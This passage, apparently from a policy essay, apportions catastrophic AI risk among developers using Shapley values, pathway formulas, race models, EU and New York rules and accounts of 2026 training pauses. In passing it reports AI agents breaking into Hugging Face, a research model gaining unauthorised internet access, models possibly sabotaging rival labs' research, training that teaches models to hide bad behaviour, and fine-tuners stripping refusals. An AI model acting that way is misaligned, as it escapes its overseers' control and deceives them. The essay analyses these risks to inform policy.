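New training methods can make a model much more capable without a new base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from later training. GLM-5.3 ranked first among open models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Anyone who learned such a method could apply it to weights they had already downloaded.

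The risk added by publishing a method can be measured in holder-weeks. Suppose a follower would have had a dangerous ability for 35 weeks of the year, and a published method lets it gain the ability eight weeks earlier, so that it has it for 43. If each week is equally dangerous, the publisher is responsible for at most eight of those 43 weeks, or 19 per cent of the follower's risk. With ten such followers, publication adds 80 holder-weeks, more than the 52 the publisher could accumulate with its own model in a year.

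The publisher's best defence is that someone else would soon have found the method. If a rival was a week away from publishing the same thing, those ten followers each got it only a week earlier, a total of ten holder-weeks. Some methods also reduce risk. Learning from human feedback, for example, makes models more useful to customers, and developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone estimating what its publication changed would have to count both effects and guess when other researchers would have developed it.

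### The one-third rule in Europe

European guidelines already distinguish originators from modifiers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects this to be rare. Even then, the modifier has to document only its changes and new training data. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce the new version's systemic risks.

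If C's model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A company that uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to improve the model becomes a provider, but one that removes its refusals with a tiny fraction of that compute does not, although AISI's findings suggest that removing them can be easy. The rule could therefore miss the modifications that use the least compute, which may be the most dangerous. It could also miss a series of modifications: if three companies in turn each used 20 per cent of the original compute, the changes would total 60 per cent, but none of the three would reach the threshold.

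The European Commission has some room to correct this. Whether a change is significant is assessed case by case, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog. The Commission also says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The guidelines are more lenient towards distillation. A developer must count the operations it uses to generate private training data, but not those used to train the model it copies. If the original took 10²⁶ operations, and the developer used 10²⁴ to generate answers and 5 × 10²⁴ to train the copy, the counted total is 6 × 10²⁴. That is below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, although the Commission could still designate the copy individually.

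### New York's vanished distillation clause

New York briefly took the opposite approach. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes the version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model distilled from one of them using more than $5 million of compute, so whether a distilled model was regulated depended partly on the model it came from.

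That clause never took effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment signed on 27 March 2026 removed it and matched the definition to California's. The current text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a frontier model by compute alone, so a distilled model that took 10²⁵ operations to train falls outside the law, however dangerous the original was.

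The law is less clear about fine-tuning. The amended bill published by the New York State Senate adds the compute used for later fine-tuning to that of the original run. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold, which seems to leave out a company that makes a small change to someone else's model. Cooley advises companies that substantially modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

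The amended law doesn't specify how to divide responsibility for a catastrophe between an originator and a modifier. It adopts California's "materially contribute" test, which both could meet, and it lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible. It requires large frontier developers to pay the regulator's costs in "pro rata shares", but a copier outside the law would pay none of them.

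### A chain of four companies

Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if an originator releases a model's weights, a fine-tuner removes the safeguards and a deployer gives an attacker access. Two fine-tuners offer to remove the safeguards, and either one would be enough.

The four companies can arrive in 24 orders. A fine-tuner makes the difference only if it arrives third, after the originator and the deployer and before the other fine-tuner. This happens in two orders, so each fine-tuner's Shapley value is 2/24, or 1/12. The two fine-tuners together have 1/6, and the originator and deployer have 5/12 each.

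If the chain's risk costs a common insurance pool $1.2 billion, the bills are:

| Rule | Originator | Each fine-tuner | Deployer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge only the first actor | $1.2 billion | $0 | $0 | $1.2 billion |
| Charge only the last actor | $0 | $0 | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Leave-one-out | $1.2 billion | $0 | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Shapley value | $500 million | $100 million | $500 million | $1.2 billion |

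Charging only the originator has practical advantages, because the originator is easy to find, probably has the most money and makes the one decision that nobody can reverse. But the deployer then has no financial reason to check its customers. Suppose checks that cost $50 million would halve the risk. They would save the deployer nothing if only the originator were charged, $250 million under the Shapley value and $600 million if the deployer bore the whole risk.

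Charging only the deployer removes the originator's reason to test a model before release or to filter dangerous material out of its training data. It also fails if the deployer is a small company that can't pay, or if the attacker runs the weights at home, so there is no deployer to charge.

Dividing the bill gives both companies a reason to act, but a weaker one. If halving the risk cost the originator $400 million and saved the pool $600 million, it would be worth doing. But under the Shapley value, the originator would save only $250 million, so it would probably refuse. A regulator could require the most valuable precautions directly instead of relying on the charge.

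The division also changes with the number of substitutes. If a second originator releases an equally capable model, the first originator's share falls from 42 per cent to 12, the second also carries 12, and the deployer's share rises from 42 to 53, although nobody has become safer. If there is only one originator and its model has no safeguards worth removing, the fine-tuners carry no share and the originator and deployer carry half each.

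Only the originator in this chain is a frontier developer. Under the Shapley value, a pool that charges only frontier developers would collect $500 million of the $1.2 billion it needs. To raise the other $700 million, it would have to find and charge the fine-tuners and the deployer, ask the public to pay, or bill the originator for the others' shares.

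## How the answer changes with the kind of catastrophe

The four companies in that chain all contributed to one kind of disaster, an attack with a modified model. Developers' contributions combine differently on other *catastrophe pathways*, or routes to disaster, so the same three developers can have very different shares from one pathway to another.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort the risks from general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from wide use across society. Malfunctions include both everyday accidents and loss of control, which need separate formulas. The report gives eight risks a section each, but concentration of power isn't one of them. Adding it makes five pathways:

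| Pathway | Total risk | Closest proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Σ uᵢhᵢ | Users, weighted by what their AI can do |
| Loss of control | 1 − Π(1 − qᵢ) | Position at the capability frontier, including internal models |
| Misuse | N × max(aᵢfᵢ) | Tests of ability combined with tests of safeguards |
| Concentration of power | Σ pᵢgᵢ | Size of the lead over other developers |
| Slow disruption | Chance that Σ dᵢ exceeds what society can absorb | Tokens or revenue |

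### Accidents and loss of control

For accidents, uᵢ is the number of people who use developer i's systems, and hᵢ is the chance that a given user sets off a catastrophe. If hᵢ is the same for every developer, each developer's share of the risk again equals its share of users.

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely hard or impossible. One such system can cause a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scenario in which a single superintelligent AI creates bioweapons, builds drones and kills everyone. That system might never have had a customer, so a developer's user numbers are a poor guide to its share of this risk.

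In the formula, qᵢ is the chance that developer i's system causes a catastrophe this way, and the product is the chance that no developer's system does. If the chances are independent and as low as 0.6 per cent for A, 0.35 per cent for B and 0.05 per cent for C, their sum of 1 per cent is very close to the total risk, so the shares are almost exactly 60, 35 and 5 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues list three things that would all have to be present: a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Suppose A's system has a 50 per cent chance of having the ability, a 4 per cent chance of being inclined to use it if so, and a 30 per cent chance of getting the opportunity if both are true. Multiplying these gives A's 0.6 per cent. A developer's position at the frontier reflects only the first factor. A could halve its risk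 without giving up its lead by halving the chance of an opportunity, for example by keeping its agents away from critical systems.

Nobody has good values for these factors. Bengio and colleagues say expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly, and they give no probability for it. They judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities, but their evidence stops in December 2025. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seven months later had at least some of those abilities, although that episode fell far short of a permanent loss of control.

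One developer's system can also endanger another's. Anthropic's February report lists eight ways its models might commit sabotage, one of which is tampering with research at other AI developers. The company expected some of those developers to use Claude Opus 4.6. If A's model tampered with B's research, and this accounted for a fifth of B's risk, attributing that part to A would raise A's share from 60 to 67 per cent and lower B's from 35 to 28 per cent.

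### Misuse and the weakest safeguards

An attacker can choose between developers. In the misuse formula, N is the number of attackers, aᵢ is the chance that an attack succeeds with unrestricted help from developer i's model, and fᵢ is the fraction of that help its safeguards fail to stop. A well-informed attacker picks the model with the highest product:

| Developer | Success with unrestricted help | Not stopped | Success after safeguards |
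|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20% | 5% | 0.010% |
| B | 0.18% | 10% | 0.018% |
| C | 0.12% | 50% | 0.060% |

C's model is the least capable but the most useful to an attacker. Ten attackers who all choose it create a total risk of about 0.6 per cent. Better safeguards at A would not reduce it. If C cut the fraction it fails to stop from 50 to 10 per cent, the attackers would switch to B and the total would fall to about 0.18 per cent. Further improvement by C would then not lower the total unless B improved too.

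Seven of the ten attackers in the earlier example chose A because its model was the most capable, but that choice makes sense only if they can get past A's safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Such a model would become the obvious choice if its safeguards failed.

The formula puts C's share of misuse at 100 per cent. It would be lower in practice if some attackers didn't know about C's model or couldn't run it. GovAI's brief examines these conditions, among others. The weighted example below gives C 80 per cent and A and B 10 per cent each. The weakest point can also be inside a careful company, as with the unfiltered contractor platforms at Anthropic that The Next Web described.

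Murray and colleagues offer the most detailed figures for misuse, though only for cyberattacks. In seven of their nine models, the expected yearly loss was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. They asked human experts to estimate AI's effect in only one scenario. Those nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

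Expected loss isn't the same as catastrophic risk. Ten thousand attacks a year that cost $100,000 each have an expected loss of $1 billion, and so does a 1 per cent annual chance of one attack that costs $100 billion, but only the $100 billion attack would be a catastrophe. The models also estimate what AI as a whole adds to losses, so turning their results into shares would require data on which developer's AI each attacker used.

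### Concentration of power

A developer has a *decisive lead* if its AI is so far ahead that whoever controls it could overpower every rival, including governments. In the formula, pᵢ is the chance that developer i is the first to gain such a lead, and gᵢ is the chance that someone then uses it to seize power. Only one developer can be first, so the values of pᵢ can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

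A developer with a modest lead in compute could account for most of the risk. Suppose a developer's chance of being first rises with the fourth power of its training compute, because better AI speeds up work on the next model. With compute figures of 50, 40 and 10, A would then have 71 per cent of the risk, B 29 and C about 0.1. The exponent is invented, but any exponent above 1 gives the leader a share of the risk larger than its share of compute. If A's internal checks made a seizure of power half as likely as at B or C, A's share would fall to 55 per cent and B's would rise to 45.

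There is little evidence on the risk that someone uses AI to seize power. In its February report, Anthropic treated this risk as one part of the threat from automated research, which it said could "disrupt the balance of power both within and between nations". It did not rate the risk separately. The formula also leaves out who seizes power. If a government took over A's laboratory and used the system against its own citizens, much of the responsibility would not be A's.

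### Slow disruption

Some harms build up gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues), as summarised in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), describes how several parts of society could each drift away from human influence and control. No particular model has to fail or disobey for this to happen.

In the formula, dᵢ is the disruption that developer i's systems add each year. Suppose A, B and C together add 10 units a year, divided in proportion to their tokens, so that A adds 5, B adds 3.5 and C adds 1.5. Society can absorb 8 units a year. The other 2 accumulate, and a catastrophe happens when the accumulated total reaches 20 units, which takes ten years. If C stopped, only 0.5 units would accumulate each year and the catastrophe would take 40 years, four times as long, even though C causes only 15 per cent of the disruption. A could prevent the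 catastrophe by cutting its disruption from 5 units to 3, which would reduce the yearly total to the 8 units society can absorb.

Measuring dᵢ is much harder than counting tokens. For jobs, Bengio and colleagues found national studies from the United States and Denmark in which AI had no discernible effect on total employment, and others in which employment fell for young workers in exposed occupations. Most studies infer the use of AI from the tasks in a job, because data on actual use by occupation are scarce. Such studies can't show which developer's system did the work. Anthropic's February report includes no threat model for slow disruption of this kind.

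### One example, three leaders

To get a single share for each developer, an analyst has to weight the pathways by how much of the aggregate risk comes through each. A developer's overall share is then its share of each pathway multiplied by that pathway's weight, added up over all of them. The example uses invented shares of three pathways:

| Pathway | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 60% | 35% | 5% |
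| Misuse | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Accidents | 20% | 70% | 10% |

A different developer comes first under each of these sets of weights:

| Loss of control, misuse and accidents | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 30% | 38% | 32% |
| 60, 30 and 10 per cent | 41% | 31% | 28% |
| 20, 70 and 10 per cent | 21% | 21% | 58% |

C always has the largest share if misuse makes up more than about 46 per cent of the risk, and never does if misuse makes up less than about 36 per cent. A and B have equal shares of misuse, so their order depends only on loss of control and accidents. A's total share is larger than B's whenever loss of control has more than twice the weight of accidents.

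Even with equal weights, the shares depend on which pathways the analyst includes. Adding concentration of power (71, 29 and about 0 per cent for A, B and C) and slow disruption (50, 35 and 15) and weighting all five pathways equally gives A 42 per cent, B 36 and C 22, which moves A from last place to first.

Weighting also assumes that every catastrophe belongs to one pathway. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence on AI can weaken society's protection against a sudden catastrophe, and that a catastrophe can speed up the loss of human influence. If a cyberattack succeeded because a city had handed its emergency services to AI, an analyst could classify it as either misuse or slow disruption. C would carry most of the blame in the first case and little in the second.

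### When developers fail together

The formula for loss of control treats the developers' chances as independent, which is wrong if they all rely on the same flawed technique, such as a training method that teaches models to hide bad behaviour instead of avoiding it.

Suppose each developer has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. In the middle column of this table, a shared technique has an 8 per cent chance of failing for everyone at once, and each developer's own mistakes account for the rest of its 10 per cent:

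| Number of developers | Independent chances | Mostly shared flaw | Entirely shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 14% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 10% |

The more flaws the developers share, the less risk each additional developer adds. Removing one developer then reduces the risk only a little, while fixing the shared technique protects everybody. But if a disaster requires several failures at once, correlation raises the risk. If each of the three developers' systems had a 10 per cent chance of failing and all three had to fail together, the risk would be 0.1 per cent if the failures were independent and 10 per cent if they came from an entirely shared flaw.

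There is good evidence that AI models make the same mistakes, at least on tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Other things equal, two models from the same company agreed only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

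Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the roughly 0.3 per cent expected if the rankings were independent. Some of those applicants may have been a poor match for the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar result for code. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Letting five models vote improved reliability less than half as much as using five independent models would have. A developer that uses a rival's model to check its own may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

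Copies of one model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Counting companies can also mislead, because the number of providers may overstate how different their models are (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026).

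*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that how much correlation a researcher finds can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions. For instance, some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so even unrelated models would agree on them more often than if they guessed at random. Exam results also can't show how likely two companies are to lose control of their systems in the same year. Bengio and colleagues say that AI agents built on the same model may fail together, but that evidence from systems in use is limited.

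### Do experts agree on the weights?

Few surveys have asked experts to compare different AI risks. One that did is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, conducted in late 2025. Experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, rating only the risks they knew well. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These are the results for four of the five risks they rated most severe:

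| Risk | Chance without new safety measures | 95% interval | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The intervals overlap heavily. They describe uncertainty about the panel's average, so individual experts' estimates probably vary more widely. The estimate for the fifth risk, false information, was 12.8 per cent, with an interval from 8.9 to 18.1.

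These figures can't serve directly as weights. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, which would add up to at least 180 per cent. The categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition is more a cause of several pathways than a separate pathway. The survey had no question about the chance of at least one catastrophe happening.

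The survey is too imprecise to show which of the three developers has the largest share of the risk. In a crude conversion, dangerous capabilities can stand for loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks for misuse, and false information for accidents. The averages then give the developers almost equal shares, with 34.6 per cent for C, 33.6 for B and 31.8 for A, but any of them can come first within the intervals. C is first with 45 per cent if misuse is at the top of its interval and the other two are at the bottom. B is first with 40 per cent if only accidents are at the top, and A is first with 38 per cent if only loss of control is.

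Experts' priorities also varied, and no risk came close to being chosen by a majority. When asked to name the three risks that concerned them most, 27 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, 24 per cent centralisation of power and 22 per cent dangerous capabilities.

The weights may also change with the size of the disaster. The survey compares its results with forecasting tournaments in which forecasters put the chance of a much larger disaster, such as one that kills 800 million people, at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. A cyberattack could plausibly cost $100 billion without killing anyone, so counting only disasters that large would probably reduce the weight of misuse through hacking. For human extinction, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists personal estimates ranging from Amodei's 10–25 per cent to Geoffrey Hinton's 50 per cent. Amodei's figure includes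 deliberate misuse, so these estimates don't all cover the same pathways.

Current evidence therefore isn't enough to determine which developer ranks first when their pathway shares differ as much as in this example. A common insurance pool would still have to choose weights for the pathways, and could at least publish them. A regulator responsible only for biological weapons doesn't need weights, because it can use the misuse shares alone.

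## Whether rivals' reactions count towards a developer's share

A developer's safeguards can depend on what its rivals do. If developer A launches a better model, developer B might rush out its own and cut its testing short. The extra danger comes from B's systems, but it wouldn't exist without A's launch. This is *induced risk*, and any rule for dividing risk has to assign it to someone.

Suppose A alone would pose 2 points of risk, and so would B. Together they pose 6, because B cuts its safeguards to keep up with A, which raises its own risk to 4. Four rules divide the risk differently:

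| Rule | A | B | Total | A saves by not launching | B saves by keeping its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge each for its own systems | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Charge the initiator for the reaction | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The total risk would fall by 4 points if A didn't launch, and by 2 if B kept its safeguards. Only leave-one-out rewards both developers by the right amount, but it attributes 8 points of risk to them when there are only 6. Assigning the risk to the initiator gives B no reason to keep its safeguards.

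### Is A responsible for what B chose?

A company that can foresee its rival's reaction should count it when deciding whether to launch. For that decision, A's figure is 4 points, regardless of whose systems create the danger.

But B also had a choice. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, which cost lives. Few people would hold Airbus responsible for those deaths, but that is a judgement about blame. A forecast of the risk could still count Airbus's progress as one of the causes.

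It can also be hard to tell which developer started a chain of reactions, because the top AI model changes so often that almost any launch could be a reaction to an earlier one.

The most important unknown is what B would have done without A. If B would have cut its safeguards anyway, it would pose 4 points of risk alone and A would add only 2. The Shapley value, leave-one-out and assigning each developer the risk from its own systems would then all give 2 points to A and 4 to B. If there were an even chance that B would have cut its safeguards anyway, the Shapley values would be 2.5 for A and 3.5 for B.

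### A race with one winner

In the best-known model of such a race, competition makes developers less careful even though none of them wants a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

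A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards rivals. The other important number, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams if µ is 1, but only a tenth of that gap if µ is 10.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins, disaster is now more likely by ε. The team stops lowering its safety when the gain per unit of safety given up, *se*/µ, equals the loss, 1/*n*. Its safety level is then µ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is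 at least *en*.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *e* is 1, so that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster:

| Weight of skill (µ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
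| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

The risk falls as skill matters more, and it usually rises with the number of teams. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak than the winner among two. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. Halving *e* in the first row, for example, cuts it from 50 per cent to zero.

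Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when all developers know their own and each other's capabilities. The leader then takes only the precautions its lead allows, so the risk is higher when the race is close.

A team with no rivals to beat would take every precaution, so all of the 50 per cent risk in the first row is induced. Each team's own system accounts for 25 points, but either team could have removed all 50 by staying out.

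### Rivals that can see and answer each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other afterwards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. When the leading firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

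Suppose racing together would increase both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety research advances at 60 per cent of the firms' top speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, their profits grow by 6 per cent a year. They are better off slowing down if racing carries a risk equivalent to at least 4 per cent a year. Even then they may race, because a firm that races alone also takes profit from its rival.

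Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race if the risk is low enough, and that only holding back is stable if the risk is high enough. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A rival's reaction can therefore reduce risk as well as increase it, since a firm gains less from speeding up if its rival will speed up too.

This model also reverses the earlier result about knowledge. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and holding back becomes harder to sustain. The two results are compatible because firms can use knowledge either to judge how many precautions they can drop, which is dangerous, or to catch a rival breaking a truce, which is useful.

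Trust also matters. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model in which a firm that stops cannot restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster. If trust is moderate, they may stop immediately or never stop, and faster detection can make things worse by tempting each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

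### How much a lone slowdown achieves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect of racing by modelling three labs that divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and improving their models. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three, so each lab ignores most of the harm its own speed could do. In the main scenario, the labs go from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1 per cent.

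If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the total risk falls much less than under the common limit. Gan notes that rivals' responses depend on how the prize works and don't necessarily reinforce the lab's restraint.

Gan attributes the difference between racing and coordination to competition for the prize and to each lab's neglect of the harm to others. Each cause's share is its effect averaged over both orders of removing the two, which is the Shapley calculation applied to causes instead of developers. Competition accounts for 65 per cent of the difference if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and 44 per cent if that chance is 25 per cent.

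The 18 months and the 75 per cent are illustrative figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose the assumed racing speed, so the model can't be evidence that competition makes real companies go that fast.

An experiment with people rather than companies gives more direct evidence of induced risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players raced each other. Unsafe moves paid more and brought faster progress, but they made a setback more likely if the player won or tied. Falling behind drove players to make unsafe choices. However, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone, so the experiment doesn't show how companies would behave when they share the danger.

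### Anthropic's argument against pausing alone

Anthropic dropped the commitment on absolute risk from its Responsible Scaling Policy because, it argued, careless rivals would set the pace if a careful developer paused. It adds that careful developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation hasn't arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

In the six-point example, A poses 2 points of risk and B poses 4. A's pause makes the world less safe only if B's risk then rises by more than 2 points. If A's customers and researchers moved to B and B's risk rose to 7, the total would rise from 6 to 7. If B instead restored its safeguards because the competitive pressure had gone, the total would fall to 2. Anthropic's argument depends on a rival that keeps racing whatever A does.

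Amodei also argues that rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, which seems to require rivals to be more responsive to what Anthropic does. Both claims could be true, since a rival gives up little by copying an easy safety practice but could lose the lead by copying a pause.

The policy's commitment to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead fits the argument, because rivals don't set the pace for a developer that is far ahead. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant, and it may rarely apply, since most models lead only briefly. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether such a commitment applies, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

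Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If every developer followed the old rule, they would all start with strong safeguards and have no excuse to weaken them, whereas under the new rule each could wait for the others to act first.

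Williams and Freund nevertheless agree that the collective-action problem is real, and prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also point out that a pause would have been a credible warning that might have prompted others to act. If the warning led to regulation, a lone pause could reduce the total risk even if no rival paused voluntarily.

Other critics reply that only a company's conduct makes it cautious. If A works as fast as a reckless rival and accepts the same risks, the argument for keeping a careful developer in the race no longer applies to it. In the example, if A cut its safeguards to match B's, it would pose 4 points of risk and the total would be 8. A pause by A would then be worse only if B's risk more than doubled, from 4 points to over 8.

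Anthropic can answer that matching a rival's speed doesn't mean matching its safeguards. Williams and Freund confirm that the new policy didn't lower any existing protections. The policy also commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if they would cost it no more than they cost the competitor. This is a good answer if safeguards work at any speed, but in Gan's model they don't work well enough. If the race continues, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 per cent.

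### Did anyone respond to the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's first pause, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* describes its second. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) covers Anthropic's pause.

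| Month | Company | What it paused | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | 2 weeks, with its largest planned run on hold for longer | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
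| November | Anthropic | The initial training of its next flagship model | At least 6 weeks | Stronger safeguards, with no incident |

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a while without its rivals stopping first. They were a burden on both companies. OpenAI said its stricter security had significantly delayed research, and that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic on Epoch's index that month, so Anthropic probably wasn't acting on its commitment to delay when it is clearly ahead.

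They are much weaker evidence on whether rivals respond to restraint. Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed. OpenAI began its second pause eight days later, but attributed it to its own model's behaviour. It resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they had found in a separate review, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

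OpenAI's leaders responded to Anthropic's November announcement within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improve. UA.News mentions no matching delay in OpenAI's own training.

The absence of a matching pause wouldn't prove that OpenAI was unwilling to pause. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese version of the article, notes that an agreement between competitors to slow down could count as illegal collusion, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. OpenAI could also make a matching pause without responding to Anthropic, since both companies faced similar incidents and public pressure, and slower development might save them money.

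Public announcements also reveal little about how fast a company is working. Anthropic continued smaller research projects during its delay, and a rival could speed up its internal work without announcing it. To measure how a company reacted to a rival's pause, an analyst would need the company's training plans from before the pause and records of its computing use during the pause. Amodei wants the law to place independent assessors inside companies and give them the same access as employees. They could collect those records, though a few pauses of several weeks would still be a small sample.

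Even good data on pauses wouldn't show how much risk A induces when it moves ahead. B might cut its safeguards when A launches and leave them weak when A later stops. A's launch would then have added 4 points of risk, but its pause would remove only 2.

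## What shares the public figures give and how far they can be trusted

The numbers for developers A, B and C are invented, but some figures for real developers are public. The table gives the newest public figures for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and two developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek and Z.ai. A blank means there is no reliable figure on the same basis as the rest of the column.

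| Developer | Compute in H100 equivalents, December 2025 | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Epoch capability index, 2026 | Safety score, July 2026 | Weights of flagship model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | $10 billion | Joint first (November) | 2.28 | Closed (December 2025) |
| Google | 1.58 million | | 150 or more (August) | 2.01 | Closed (December 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | $17 billion | Joint first (November) | 2.66 | Closed (December 2025) |
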